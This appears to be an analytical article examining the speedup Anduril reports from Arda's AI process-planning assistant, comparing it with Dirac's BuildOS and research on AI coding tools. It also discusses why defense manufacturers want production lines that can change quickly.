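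How tight a screw should be depends on the materials, the load and any thread-locking glue, so the screw's shape isn't enough to determine the torque, and someone has to record it. D'Souza and colleagues' software can state a torque only if its product record contains one, and it flags bolts that lack one. The PDFs and PLM data that Arda's assistant reads may supply some of the missing values.

Even the geometry can be incomplete. Harlacher and Friedrich report that many CAD models lack reliable information about which surfaces touch and how, and that designers don't follow consistent rules. Converting a file to a simpler format can also discard the recorded connections between parts. A planner must then infer from the shapes whether a rod is a screw or a smooth pin, which matters because the two are removed differently.

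Task times also come from outside the CAD file. Hartmann and colleagues' planner requires the user to supply them, along with facts such as how difficult each part is to handle. Factories can time their workers or add up standard times for movements such as reaching and grasping, but both methods have errors, and workers can't be timed on a new product before they start building it. In the drone example, the first station has exactly 20 minutes of work, so the line will fall behind if the motors take 13 minutes instead of the estimated 12.

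Workers' know-how is probably the hardest to capture. An experienced assembler may know that a cable goes in more easily with a slight twist, or that a part feels seated before it really is. *AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations* (2026) tries to extract such knowledge from video of experts at work, including some from the worker's own viewpoint. In a test where a workstation was taken apart, the software recognized the expert's actions, worked out which steps depended on which, and recommended valid next steps. One recording was enough to produce useful guidance, and additional recordings made it more reliable.

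## How much time has the assistant saved, and what do the figures show?

Anduril says its engineers used to need 10 hours to write a basic set of work instructions and now need 15 minutes, which is 40 times faster. More complex engineering work used to take up to 30 hours and now takes about 2.5, which is 12 times faster. Dina attributes both figures to Anduril. They came out at Arda's launch, and neither company appears to have published the data behind them.

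The second figure, a drop from "up to 30 hours" to "about 2.5 hours", is vaguer than the first because it seems to compare the slowest jobs with an average. If a typical complex job used to take 15 hours, the typical speedup would be six times instead of 12.

Grimm, Anduril's chief operating officer, made a broader claim in a statement that Nexithon Technologies reproduces. He said the company's manufacturing engineers have to keep up with constant design changes while scaling up production, and added, "We would be behind on our production goals without it." This seems to be the only public claim that Arda has affected how much Anduril produces.

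Grimm's statement is hard to check because Anduril has published little about its goals. When the first Ohio-built Fury left the line in July, the company had not yet announced how many the factory would make, according to Military Times' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026). Nobody can observe what Anduril would have done without Arda, either. It might have hired more engineers or relied more on Dirac's software. But Grimm is well placed to know what holds up production, and his statement suggests that planning work was one cause of delay.

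### What the figures leave out

Anduril has not disclosed how many jobs it timed or how it chose them. An average over 200 consecutive jobs would be much stronger evidence than a single demonstration on a simple product. It is also unclear what counts as a "basic" set of instructions. The battery tray's instructions might run to a few pages, and those for a missile's guidance section could be far longer.

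The most important thing Anduril hasn't said is whether the 15 minutes includes the engineer's review. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to check a set of instructions, whether a colleague or the agent wrote them. If Anduril left checking out of both figures, the whole job fell from 12 hours to 2.25, which is about five times faster instead of 40. If one draft in ten is also so poor that the engineer has to start again and spend ten hours on it, the average job takes another hour, and the speedup falls below four. The review time and failure rate here are invented, and a fourfold speedup would still be very good, but the result depends heavily on facts that Anduril hasn't published.

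Arda seems to expect mistakes. In an advertisement on the recruiting site Standout, it seeks a manufacturing engineer who can spot what is "wrong, incomplete, unrealistic, or unsafe" in an AI-generated plan. The page doesn't include an error rate, and it mixes in another company's details, so it is weaker evidence than an advertisement on Arda's own site would be.

It is also unclear whether Anduril measured the times or asked engineers to estimate them. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* describes a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and a misjudgment of that size could not account for a 40-fold gain. But the old time of 10 hours may well be a recollection, and people might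 remember slow jobs better than ones that went smoothly.

The time saved also depends on what the engineer used before. Dirac announced in January that its software had cut the time needed to write instructions at Anduril from 12 hours to 90 minutes. An engineer who already had Dirac's software would save 75 minutes by switching to Arda's, rather than almost ten hours.

### Does the assistant cut manual labor?

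Both published figures concern work that engineers do at a desk. A short summary on the news site NewsBytes credits the assistant with cutting manual labor, but the figures don't support this if "manual labor" means assembling products. Writing the instructions faster doesn't shorten the 88 minutes that the worker at the drone line's fourth station needs to fit the longer tray and do the station's other tasks.

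The mistake may come from mixing up two uses of the word "manual". McGrew's launch post describes a platform for "manual assembly lines". Nexithon Technologies writes that the software removes "manual translation between design and factory floor", which is the engineer's work of turning a design into a plan.

The assistant might save assembly workers some time indirectly. A better assembly order means less turning and reaching, which is how von Arx and colleagues' planner reduced assembly time in simulation. Clear pictures could also help new workers learn faster. But neither company has reported a change in assembly time or in the number of workers a line needs. McGrew presents Arda as a source of factory jobs. According to The News International, he told CNBC that building smartphones in the United States would bring in American jobs instead of taking them away. The automated lines Arda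 plans to build next would need fewer assembly workers, but that product is still a prototype.

The engineers' time also adds to the labor cost of each drone, by an amount that depends on how often the design changes. The assistant saves 9.75 hours, or 585 minutes, on each basic set of instructions. If the factory builds 3,000 drones before the next change, that is only about 12 seconds per drone, but if it builds 30, the saving is almost 20 minutes per drone. Anduril revises its products constantly, so it has much more to gain than a company whose designs rarely change, such as a maker of washing machines.

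### How much sooner does a design change reach the floor?

Suppose a design change takes 80 working hours to reach the factory floor, with each step starting when the previous one ends. Ten of those hours go to writing instructions. The other 70 go to revising the parts list, altering the cradle, getting approvals, waiting for the new trays and letting workers practice. If the assistant cuts the writing to 15 minutes, the total becomes:

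80 − 10 + 0.25 = 70.25 hours

The change arrives about 12% sooner. A faster assistant would barely help, since cutting the writing time to zero would save only 12.5%. Nexithon Technologies contrasts a revision that reaches the floor in an afternoon with one that waits for an engineer to rebuild the process. In this example, a revision could reach the floor in an afternoon only if the other 70 hours almost disappeared as well.

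Other changes would benefit much more, or not at all:

| Design change | Before | With the assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 80 hours are instruction writing | 80 hours | 70.25 hours | 12% |
| As above, and another 30 hours are complex engineering that now takes 2.5 | 80 hours | 42.75 hours | 47% |
| No new parts or fixtures, and 10 of 16 hours are instruction writing | 16 hours | 6.25 hours | 61% |
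| New trays take 240 hours to arrive, and the engineer writes the instructions in the meantime | 240 hours | 240 hours | none |

The third row might describe a change that only moves the radio bracket from one station to another. In the last row, the timing depends on the supplier, so the engineer gets most of ten hours back for other work, but the drones don't change any sooner.

The saving could be largest where changes have to wait for an engineer. Suppose each change takes 20 hours of an engineer's time, half of it spent on instructions. An engineer who works 40 hours a week can handle two changes a week. If three arrive every week, the backlog grows by one a week, and after ten weeks a new change has to wait five weeks. With the assistant, each change takes 10.25 hours, so three take about 31 hours and there is no backlog. In this example, roughly halving the work per change prevents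 a delay that would have reached five weeks and kept growing.

This may be close to what happened at Anduril, and it would fit Grimm's remark about engineers keeping up with designers. If 100 engineers on 40-hour weeks spent half their time on instructions, as Dirac describes, they would spend 2,000 hours a week on them. Doing all of that work 40 times faster would take 50 hours and save 1,950, the working time of almost 49 engineers. The real saving must be smaller, because many instructions aren't basic and someone has to check them. But even a quarter of those 1,950 hours would equal hiring about 12 engineers. Grimm's statement would then be quite believable, even if the assistant hadn't made any step on the factory floor faster.

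### What happened when programmers got faster

McGrew compares Arda's product with Claude and Cursor. Researchers have studied how such tools affect programmers' output in far more detail than anyone has studied Arda. Two 2026 studies are especially useful because they measure finished work as well as activity.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using records of their AI tool use. It counted commits, which are saved changes to code. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types increased commits by 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

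The gains shrank at each later stage. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the number of projects rose by 50%, but the number of releases rose by only 30%. The researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, since those agents can't release software directly. The 30% should therefore probably be compared with 140% rather than 180%, which still leaves a wide gap. App stores also received more new apps, but total downloads didn't rise.

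Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where a higher value means one can more easily replace the other. At zero, extra AI effort would be useless without extra human work. At 0.25, the amount of human effort soon limits what more AI effort can add, much as the other 70 hours limit the savings from faster instructions in the 80-hour example.

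The second study found a larger gain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company gave developers unlimited use of Cursor and, later, Claude Code. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before the company adopts them. The average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

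Some of that increase may have had other causes. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they could link a rise of about 46% to AI use. They also found little sign that developers were gaming the target. The typical pull request got larger, whereas splitting work into pieces would have made it smaller. The company also didn't reverse a greater share of changes afterward, though they note that counting reversals misses many defects.

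However, each reviewer had about twice as much to check, because the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

Anduril could face the same pressure. In the example with two hours of checking, the assistant raises checking from a sixth of the job to almost 90%. An engineer who still wants to go faster can only do so by spending less time on checking. Software companies can hand some of their checking to automated reviewers and tests, but this is much harder to do with a process plan.

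Finished drones are Anduril's equivalent of software releases, and an even smaller share of the time saved is likely to result in additional drones. A company can copy a finished program for almost nothing, but workers have to assemble every drone from purchased parts. Anduril does have one advantage over the makers of the unwanted apps, because the Air Force has already awarded it a contract for Fury.

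The gains may also grow with practice. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and took around nine months of use to double. Anduril had worked with Arda for about a year when it reported its figures, so its engineers were probably past the slow start. Eastwood reports that Demirer advises moving people to the stages that now slow down the rest. If Anduril does this, its engineers could spend the hours they save on fixtures or on getting parts sooner, and the saved time would do more to speed up production.

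### Can Anduril judge its own partner fairly?

Founders Fund co-led Arda's first funding round and has also invested in Anduril. Trae Stephens, a partner at the firm, is Anduril's executive chairman and met Luckey at one of the firm's retreats in 2014, according to Contrary Research. The firm therefore benefits when investors think well of either company. Anduril's figures help Arda justify its valuation and support Anduril's reputation for producing weapons faster than its older rivals.

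Anduril and Arda also have personal ties. Schimpf says in a16z's *How AI Is Changing Warfare* that he, Stephens and Grimm worked at Palantir before they founded Anduril. McGrew worked there for more than ten years, so he may well have known Grimm long before Arda existed. None of this is improper, and people often buy from former colleagues because they know how good their work is. But Anduril also helped design the product, and people tend to be generous about projects they have worked on.

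On the other hand, a design partner is probably in the best position to judge how much time the assistant saves. Anduril's engineers use the software in their own work, and only they know how long the same work took before. An outside researcher would need access to weapons drawings to repeat the comparison, and Anduril is unlikely to allow that. Anduril also has a competing product from Dirac, so it doesn't have to keep using software that fails.

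Anduril would also lose far more from late deliveries than it could gain by flattering a startup, so it has little reason to run its production on a tool that slows it down. Its use of the assistant is therefore good evidence that the assistant is useful, but weaker evidence that it is 40 times faster, because Anduril could have good reason to use the software every day and still publish its most impressive example.

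Other manufacturers should probably expect to save less time. Arda has already fitted its software to Anduril's files and ways of working, and a new customer would start without that. Similarly, He and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit because the company they studied was unusually keen on AI and did not cap its use.

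## How does Arda fit with the other manufacturing software Anduril uses?

Arda is one of several outside suppliers whose software Anduril has brought into ArsenalOS, its own system for planning and running production. Most of these suppliers do different jobs, but Dirac's product does much the same job as Arda's.

### What ArsenalOS connects

Many factories use separate programs for design, parts lists, purchasing, floor work and inspection, and people have to move information between them. If an engineer adds two screws to the imaginary battery tray, for example, someone may have to enter the change in the PLM software, tell purchasing and then update the MES. Each handover takes time and can introduce mistakes.

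ArsenalOS is Anduril's attempt to join these programs. Anduril's job advertisement *Senior Product Manager, Manufacturing and Industrial Design Systems* describes a single environment that runs "from concept to build to field feedback" and also connects workers, machines and test equipment. Field feedback matters because a fault may appear only after delivery. If trays start to crack in flight, engineers need to find out which design those drones had and who else has drones of that design.

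Anduril introduced ArsenalOS in 2024 with its plans for large weapons factories. It was meant to combine a manufacturing execution system (MES) with enterprise resource planning, the software companies use to track orders, stock and purchases (Mobility Engineering Technology). Chris Brose, now Anduril's president, said that Lattice, the software that links Anduril's weapons and sensors, would power ArsenalOS (Defense News, *Anduril to open software based manufacturing hub to scale production*, 2024). It probably helps that the Ohio factory is new. Grimm told reporters there that Anduril doesn't have to build on old IT systems (Cushman, *Anduril looks to commercial industry as it aims to scale*).

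ArsenalOS is probably a collection of bought and in-house software rather than a single program. At least one Anduril team keeps its parts lists in Siemens' Teamcenter. Anduril has advertised for a software engineer to work on Forge, its in-house software for supply chains and manufacturing, and its advertisement for a product manager mentions another in-house system, ProdOS. Anduril doesn't appear to have explained publicly how the roles of Forge and ProdOS differ.

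It is also unclear how much of ArsenalOS is finished. Mitchell says in *Anduril's factories can retool in days*, an article on a recruiting site, that the company is still hiring people to complete it. The most detailed recent descriptions concern Arsenal-2, a shipyard near Baltimore where Anduril plans to make submarine parts. ArsenalOS would connect fabrication, outfitting (installing pipes, cables and equipment in a section of a ship), inspection and documentation there, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anduril’s $3.7B Arsenal-2 yard to make Virginia-class parts*. Portal Obronny's *Anduril wchodzi do programu Virginia* adds the flow of materials to the list and reports that Anduril expects digital work instructions to help new welders and electricians learn faster. These are still plans, as the yard isn't due to start operating until 2030.

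### Where Arda sits

Nexithon Technologies reports that Anduril runs Arda inside ArsenalOS but doesn't explain how the two are connected. Arda's output matches the part of ArsenalOS that covers everything before assembly starts. A job advertisement for a product manager responsible for that part lists software for trial assemblies on a computer, factory layout, process planning and work instructions. The advertisement doesn't name Arda, but the job includes spreading new tools that let engineers "10X their work".

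Running "inside" ArsenalOS could mean as little as opening Arda from an ArsenalOS screen. Arda would be much more useful if it could also exchange data with the other programs. Then, when an engineer approved the plan for the longer tray, the new routing and the six tightness checks would go straight to the MES. Otherwise someone would have to copy them into the MES, which could easily take longer than the 15 minutes Anduril reports for a basic set of instructions.

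Arda may eventually want a larger role. The Wall Street Journal article that Slashdot quotes described software to coordinate a whole factory, much as Anduril intends ArsenalOS to do. A manufacturer without such a system might buy one from Arda, but Anduril has less reason to and may prefer to keep using Arda only for planning.

### Gecko Robotics: a supplier with a different job

Gecko Robotics, a Pittsburgh inspection company, is a simpler example of an outside supplier connected to ArsenalOS. Its robots move ultrasonic sensors over metal to look for hidden flaws. The sensor sends a pulse of sound into a weld and times the echo. In undamaged metal, the echo returns from the far side at a predictable time, so an earlier echo can mean there is a crack inside. Inspectors call this nondestructive testing because it doesn't damage the part.

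On 8 October 2026, Anduril and Gecko announced that Gecko's robots and its data platform, Cantilever, would become part of Anduril's factory software, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Why Anduril is qualifying submarine welds two years before its shipyard opens* (2026). Gecko's technology will inspect submarine parts under SUBSAFE, the US Navy's certification program for components that keep a submarine watertight. Bill Noderer, who runs Anduril's shipbuilding business, said Anduril is integrating the technology with ArsenalOS to shorten the wait for inspections, The Vanguard USA reports. Work has already begun at a smaller Anduril plant in Orange County, California, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Awards $300M Contract to Robotic-Inspection Startup Gecko*.

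MarineLink's *Gecko Robotics, Anduril to Accelerate American Shipbuilding with Robotics, AI* reports that Gecko reduces inspection time for forged parts by up to 90%, and that people with no inspection experience can become productive after as little as an hour of training. Both figures are best cases from other customers, so they don't show what Gecko will achieve at Anduril.

Gecko's work hardly overlaps with Arda's. A process plan specifies that a weld needs an ultrasonic check, and Gecko's robot carries it out. The inspection results could also help improve the plan. If the same weld failed on every fifth part, a manufacturing engineer would need those results to notice the pattern, and might then want to change the order of welding. Nobody appears to have said whether Gecko's results reach Arda, or whether Anduril uses Arda to plan submarine parts.

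### What Dirac's BuildOS does

On 19 January 2026, Dirac announced a multi-year deal making it Anduril's "core partner" for AI-written work instructions. TBPN Digest reports that the deal covers all of Anduril's factories. The "DRA" in its report refers to Dirac, not Arda. It also reports that Grimm first contacted Dirac's chief executive, Aronshtein, about two years earlier, after a demonstration of Dirac's product, BuildOS, circulated among people in manufacturing technology.

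According to Dirac, Anduril also considered extending the large software packages already on the market and building its own tool, and its internal tools team had about 280 people. Cy Sack, Anduril's head of business systems, said in the announcement that BuildOS was the first platform the company had evaluated that modeled work instructions correctly.

BuildOS keeps one model of the product and the factory, including the product's variants and assembly steps. Dirac says the software reads the CAD geometry, infers the steps and how they depend on each other, and derives the instructions from them. BuildOS works a bit like a spreadsheet, where changing one number updates every total that depends on it.

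This is especially useful for a product with many variants. TBPN Digest gives the example of an Australian customer who needs a different radio bracket from the US military's. Suppose the imaginary drone comes in six versions that differ only in their brackets. If the factory keeps six manuals, an engineer who lengthens the battery tray has to correct the tray pages in all of them. With BuildOS, the engineer should be able to change the tray once in the model, and the software would update all six sets of instructions. Someone would still have to check that the longer tray doesn't hit any of the six brackets.

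Dirac's reported fall from 12 business hours to 90 minutes works out as follows:

(12 − 1.5) ÷ 12 = 0.875, or 87.5%

This makes the work eight times faster, although Dirac also describes the speedup as about tenfold. The figure is an average from the first deployments at Anduril. Dirac also said Anduril expected much broader benefits, such as getting design changes through production in minutes instead of days, but did not report these as results.

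Dirac has since described its product more ambitiously. In an August announcement about its work with Microsoft, Dirac (2026) called BuildOS a process planning platform that drafts plans as well as instructions, "with engineers approving instead of authoring". It reported that customers had cut the time to create instructions by up to 95% and the time to release a design change by up to 85%. It also claimed that the first build of a product can be up to 85% faster. These "up to" figures are Dirac's best results, and the announcement doesn't link any of them to Anduril.

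### How the two products compare

By August, Dirac offered most of what Arda announced in October. The table uses the companies' own descriptions, taken from announcements and news reports.

| | Arda | Dirac's BuildOS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | CAD files, PDFs, PLM data and product requirements | CAD and PLM data, with a model of the factory |
| Outputs | Operations, tools, fixtures, checks, stations and visual work instructions | Process plans, work instructions and updates after design changes |
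| Engineer's part | Reviews and refines each step | Approves the drafts |
| Savings at Anduril | Basic instructions: 10 hours to 15 minutes. Complex engineering work: up to 30 hours to about 2.5 | Instructions: 12 business hours to 90 minutes |
| Stated role | An interface and agent for manufacturing engineers, inside ArsenalOS | Core partner for work instructions and a "core enabler" of ArsenalOS |

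The inputs may differ less than the table suggests, since Arda needs factory data too and Dirac's customers presumably have PDFs.

The kind of AI may be a more important difference. Dirac says its AI "deterministically reasons" over manufacturing data, which would mean that it always produces the same output from the same input. UA.News reports that Arda uses a mixture of models. These probably include language models, which may word the same step differently each time. An engineer who changed the tray and asked for new instructions might find that the pages about the motors had also changed and needed checking. Arda could avoid this by having its agent edit only the affected pages, as coding agents usually do. Dirac's phrase may not describe all of BuildOS, so the two products could be more alike than their makers' descriptions suggest.

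The reported time savings can't show which program is faster, because Arda's 97.5% reduction is for "basic" instructions, while Dirac's 87.5% is an average over varied work. Either program might take 15 minutes for a simple product and several hours for a complicated one.

The two old times could also include different work. Suppose that preparing a set of instructions takes ten hours of writing and two of entering the routing in the MES. If Arda's figures covered only the writing and Dirac's covered both, the whole job would take 2.25 hours with Arda and 1.5 with Dirac, so Dirac would be faster despite its smaller percentage. Dirac's "business hours" might also measure elapsed time during the working day, including time spent waiting for a colleague's answer, while Arda's hours might count only the time an engineer spent working.

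Anduril has not published a comparison of the two programs. It could compare them by giving both the same 50 design changes and timing how long engineers take to get each plan ready for the factory floor. It may already be collecting suitable data, since the product manager's duties include developing measures of how long engineers spend on each process.

### Does Anduril use both?

Neither Anduril nor its suppliers appear to have said whether Anduril uses both Arda's and Dirac's software, divides the work between them or has replaced one with the other. The dates make this harder to determine, because if Anduril and Arda had worked together for about a year by October 2026, Anduril was already helping Arda develop its software when it signed the deal with Dirac. In the January announcement, Grimm called Dirac "the only team that understood this problem from first principles". Nine months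 later he said Anduril would be behind on its production goals without Arda. Customers tend to praise suppliers generously in the suppliers' announcements, and he may have meant both statements.

Anduril might use Arda and Dirac's BuildOS for different products. Dirac's January announcement described an initial deployment that would expand to more manufacturing programs, so BuildOS hadn't yet reached some products. A split could also explain why Arda's comparison starts from ten hours rather than the 90 minutes Dirac had already reported. It would be easy to run, because each product would have only one plan. But it fits less well with TBPN Digest's report that Dirac's deal covers every factory, unless Anduril is still rolling out BuildOS within them.

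Another possibility is that Arda works out the process plan and BuildOS produces the instructions. This would fit Dirac's title of core partner for work instructions and Arda's separate figure for complex engineering work. However, Anduril also credits Arda with writing instructions faster. The two programs would also have to keep their models consistent. If Arda moved the radio bracket to the fourth station while BuildOS still had it at the third, the worker at the third station would fit the bracket too early and hide a screw. ArsenalOS would have to pass every change from one program to the other, or Anduril would have to decide which program's model was correct.

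Arda may also have replaced BuildOS at some or all sites. A multi-year contract doesn't rule this out, since a company can keep paying for software that few of its engineers use. Dirac's August announcement didn't mention Anduril, but it was about selling through Microsoft, so the omission is very weak evidence of a replacement.

Or Anduril may still be trying out several products. Canvas GFX's customer story *Anduril drives autonomous workflows* says Anduril uses Canvas Envision, a third product for writing work instructions. The story is undated, so Anduril may have dropped Envision long ago. But a company that has bought three products for much the same task may well be willing to buy a fourth, and it would have good reason to keep two suppliers competing while AI tools improve so quickly.

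## Why do defense manufacturers want production lines that can change quickly?

Anduril's executives expect their products to change all the time, and they want factories that can keep up. The company has bought at least three programs for writing work instructions, which would be odd if its products rarely changed. The war in Ukraine strongly supports the executives' case, because drones there can go out of date within weeks. They also cite America's missile shortage, which supports it less directly. A third reason is more specific to Anduril, which makes many products in modest numbers.

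### Drones that go out of date in weeks

Russia's Geran, a version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone, is probably the best-documented example. It finds its target with the help of satellite navigation, so Ukraine jams the satellite signals. Russia responds by giving the drone's receiver more antenna elements, which lets it cancel interference from more directions. Four elements can resist three jammers, and eight can resist seven. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, dates the changes:

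| When | Antenna on the Geran |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | A Russian unit with 4 elements replaces an Iranian one with 4 |
| January 2025 | Chinese unit with its elements in a circle |
| March 2025 | Chinese unit with 16 elements in two rings |
| June 2025 | Chinese unit with 16 elements in a square grid |
| End of 2025 | Russian unit with 16 elements in three rows |

New drones also reach the front quickly. In October 2025, Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran seven days after workers installed its satellite receiver.

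Most of these changes didn't alter the airframe. Engineers swapped one module for another or taped a new one to the outside, which probably disrupts an assembly line about as much as the longer battery tray would. Making the drone much faster was harder, because the airframe was too weak for the jet engine that doubled its top speed to about 300 miles per hour. In 2026 Russia introduced two models with new airframes, and CSIS reports that it cut drone output while it rearranged its production lines for them. The size of the cut is unclear, but Russia was sending 100 to 200 drones on a typical night that spring, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones to survive Ukraine’s cheap*, so any pause would have hurt its air campaign.

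Ukraine's drones change quickly too. Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers, for *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. In 2023 small attack drones mostly used radio bands at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, which forced the other side to spread its jammers more thinly. One interviewee said the drones needed different circuit boards and new software within a year, so the changes affected assembly workers as well as programmers.

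Samuel Bendett, a drone analyst at the research organization CNA, estimated that the two sides developed new drones and defenses every two weeks to three months, according to the think tank CEPA. If that is roughly right, and changing the automation takes three to six months, as McGrew estimates, the enemy could introduce a new countermeasure before an automated drone line had finished adapting to the last one.

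It is less clear how often Anduril's larger weapons would have to change. A cruise missile costs far more than a small drone and needs more testing, so its maker will be slower to change it. But an enemy will also try to disrupt its navigation and electronics, and a war with China would probably force changes that nobody has planned for.

### Missiles that take years to replace

The war with Iran in 2026 used up some missiles far faster than American factories make them. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* reports that US forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States had bought an average of 86 a year over the previous decade, so the war used almost 12 years' worth of purchases. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* reports that the war also used about half of the country's Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming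 missiles.

Park estimates how long the recovery will take:

| Missile | Recent output per year | Planned capacity per year | Prewar stock restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Under 200 | Over 1,000 | Late 2030 |
| THAAD interceptor | 96 | 400 | End of 2029 |
| Patriot interceptor (PAC-3 MSE) | About 650 | 2,000 | 2029 or later |

Analysts had warned of such shortages. In Taiwan war games that CSIS published in 2023, American forces usually ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week. Brose told a House committee in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* (2024) that years of war games pointed to the same problem. According to *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026), CSIS analysts warned in November 2026 that the military might have to fall back on weapons with ranges under 300 miles. Aircraft and ships have to get closer to the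 enemy to launch such weapons.

Slow assembly explains only part of the delay. For the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, Park expects the Pentagon to need six months of the fiscal year to sign a contract. The first missile should arrive 36 months later, and the last one 11 months after that:

6 + 36 + 11 = 53 months

Most of the 36 months must go to obtaining parts and finishing earlier orders. An assistant that drafts an assembly plan in minutes would barely shorten this schedule, especially for a missile the factory already builds.

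The simplest way to fix a shortage of one missile with a stable design is a large line that builds only that missile, but such a line is hard to keep busy in peacetime. When the United States was buying 86 Tomahawks a year, a line with room for 1,000 a year would have used less than 9% of its capacity. After the Cold War the Pentagon regarded spare capacity as wasteful, and missiles often lost out to ships and aircraft when budgets were tight, according to CSIS. Rumbaugh and Karako, in *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, also list the rise and fall of demand among the main obstacles to higher output. Their report had funding from three companies in the missile business, but the purchase records support this finding.

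A production line that can change quickly could build whatever the military was buying in peacetime, then switch to the scarcest missile in a war. Brose said Anduril wants its factories to move people, machines and materials between products in this way. The idea is sensible, but Anduril doesn't appear to have publicly demonstrated such a switch at scale.

### Many products in modest numbers

Car companies can afford a lot of automation because they build so many similar cars. Brose told the committee that one Tesla factory makes 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week. The Pentagon requested 550 extended-range JASSM missiles and 34 Tomahawks in its budget for all of fiscal year 2024.

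Anduril's orders are larger than that but spread over its roughly 30 core products, and its planned shipyard near Baltimore will add submarine parts. President Trump said the government will own about 40% of the yard, according to *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play* (Williams, 2026). One of Anduril's biggest orders is for the ground-launched version of its Barracuda-500M cruise missile. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* says the first 1,000 are due in 2027, which works out to about four per working day.

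Production runs may get longer. The Air Force plans to request more than 27,000 low-cost cruise missiles over five years, and the Pentagon wants about 10,000 ground-launched ones by the beginning of 2030. Several companies will share these orders. CSIS calculates that weapons costing less than $600,000 each made up about 49% of the guided munitions the Pentagon requested for fiscal year 2027, and that their share will exceed 70% in 2031. If Anduril wins orders for many thousands of one missile and the design stabilizes, a line built only for that missile could become cheaper than a flexible one.

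### What a design change costs per unit

The number of units built between design changes matters because each unit has to carry a share of the setup cost. Setup includes machines, fixtures, programming, planning and trial runs:

cost per unit = (setup cost ÷ units built before the next design change) + cost of building each unit

Suppose an automated station for fitting the battery tray costs $1 million to set up and $20 per drone to run. For simplicity, assume a design change makes the station useless.

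- 100 drones: $1,000,000 ÷ 100 + $20 = $10,020 per drone
- 10,000 drones: $1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 + $20 = $120 per drone

A manual station might need only $20,000 for fixtures, tools, planning and training, but $150 of labor per drone. Its total cost would be $350 per drone over a run of 100 and $152 over a run of 10,000. The automated station would therefore cost far more per drone on the short run and slightly less on the long run, with the two costing the same at about 7,500 drones.

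Ukraine's figures suggest that short production runs are more realistic in a drone war. According to Molloy, more than 500 Ukrainian companies made 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, an average of at most 9,000 each. On Bendett's estimate of the cycle, the average company would build about 2,250 drones per design if it changed designs every three months, and about 350 if it changed every two weeks. Both numbers are well below 7,500. The largest companies build far more than the average, and many design changes wouldn't affect a particular station, since a new radio doesn't change how the battery goes in. Even so, buying equipment that could build only one design would be a big risk.

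The calculation changes if the factory can adapt the station instead of replacing it. Suppose the factory builds 10,000 drones in total, but changes the design after every 500. That makes 20 designs and 19 changes. The cost of fitting the tray then depends mostly on the cost of each change:

| Station | Cost of each design change | Average cost per drone |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, replaced each time | $1,000,000 | $2,020 |
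| Automated, adapted with difficulty | $200,000 | $500 |
| Automated, adapted easily | $30,000 | $177 |
| Manual | $20,000 | $190 |

The automated station is cheaper than the manual one only if each change costs less than about $37,000. The formula leaves out the drones the factory can't build while it changes the line. In a war, a change that stopped the line for three months would be unacceptable even if it cost nothing.

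Planning is part of the setup cost, and it adds most to the cost of each item when production runs are short. *Manufacturing and the US Economy*, an essay by the blogger Austin Vernon, argues that American factories are good at making large quantities of products that rarely change but bad at small orders. Vernon blames office work such as quoting prices and programming machines, which can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars before anyone cuts metal. He cites SendCutSend, a company with annual sales of more than $100 million, as evidence that software can remove much of this cost. Customers upload a design for a metal part and get an immediate price, and the company's software prepares the machine instructions.

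Arda's assistant could reduce the same kind of cost at Anduril, but the direct saving would be modest. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, the hours Anduril reports saving on one basic set of instructions and one complex job are worth $3,725, or about $7 per drone over a run of 500. The time saved would matter more than the money if it let the factory switch to a better drone a week earlier.

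### Reconfigurable manufacturing

Engineers were working on this problem long before the war in Ukraine. In the 1999 paper *Reconfigurable Manufacturing Systems*, Yoram Koren and colleagues proposed a production line designed from the start to change quickly, as a compromise between the two main kinds of automated line.

A dedicated line makes one product, or a few nearly identical ones. Its machines are designed for that product, so each unit is quick and cheap to make as long as demand stays high. If the design changes or customers stop buying, the company may have to scrap much of the equipment.

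A flexible line uses general-purpose, computer-controlled machines that workers can switch from one part to another by loading a new program. This is useful when nobody knows what the factory will have to make next. But these machines are expensive and often slower than dedicated ones, and the factory pays for abilities it may never use.

A reconfigurable line has standard modules that the factory can add, remove or rearrange. Koren and colleagues intended it for a family of similar products, so it needs only enough flexibility to make those products. For the battery tray, the station might have one robot arm with a gripper and a screwdriver that bolt onto standard mounts. If the tray gets longer, engineers fit a wider gripper. If demand doubles, they add another screwdriver module instead of building a second line. They still have to program and test each new arrangement.

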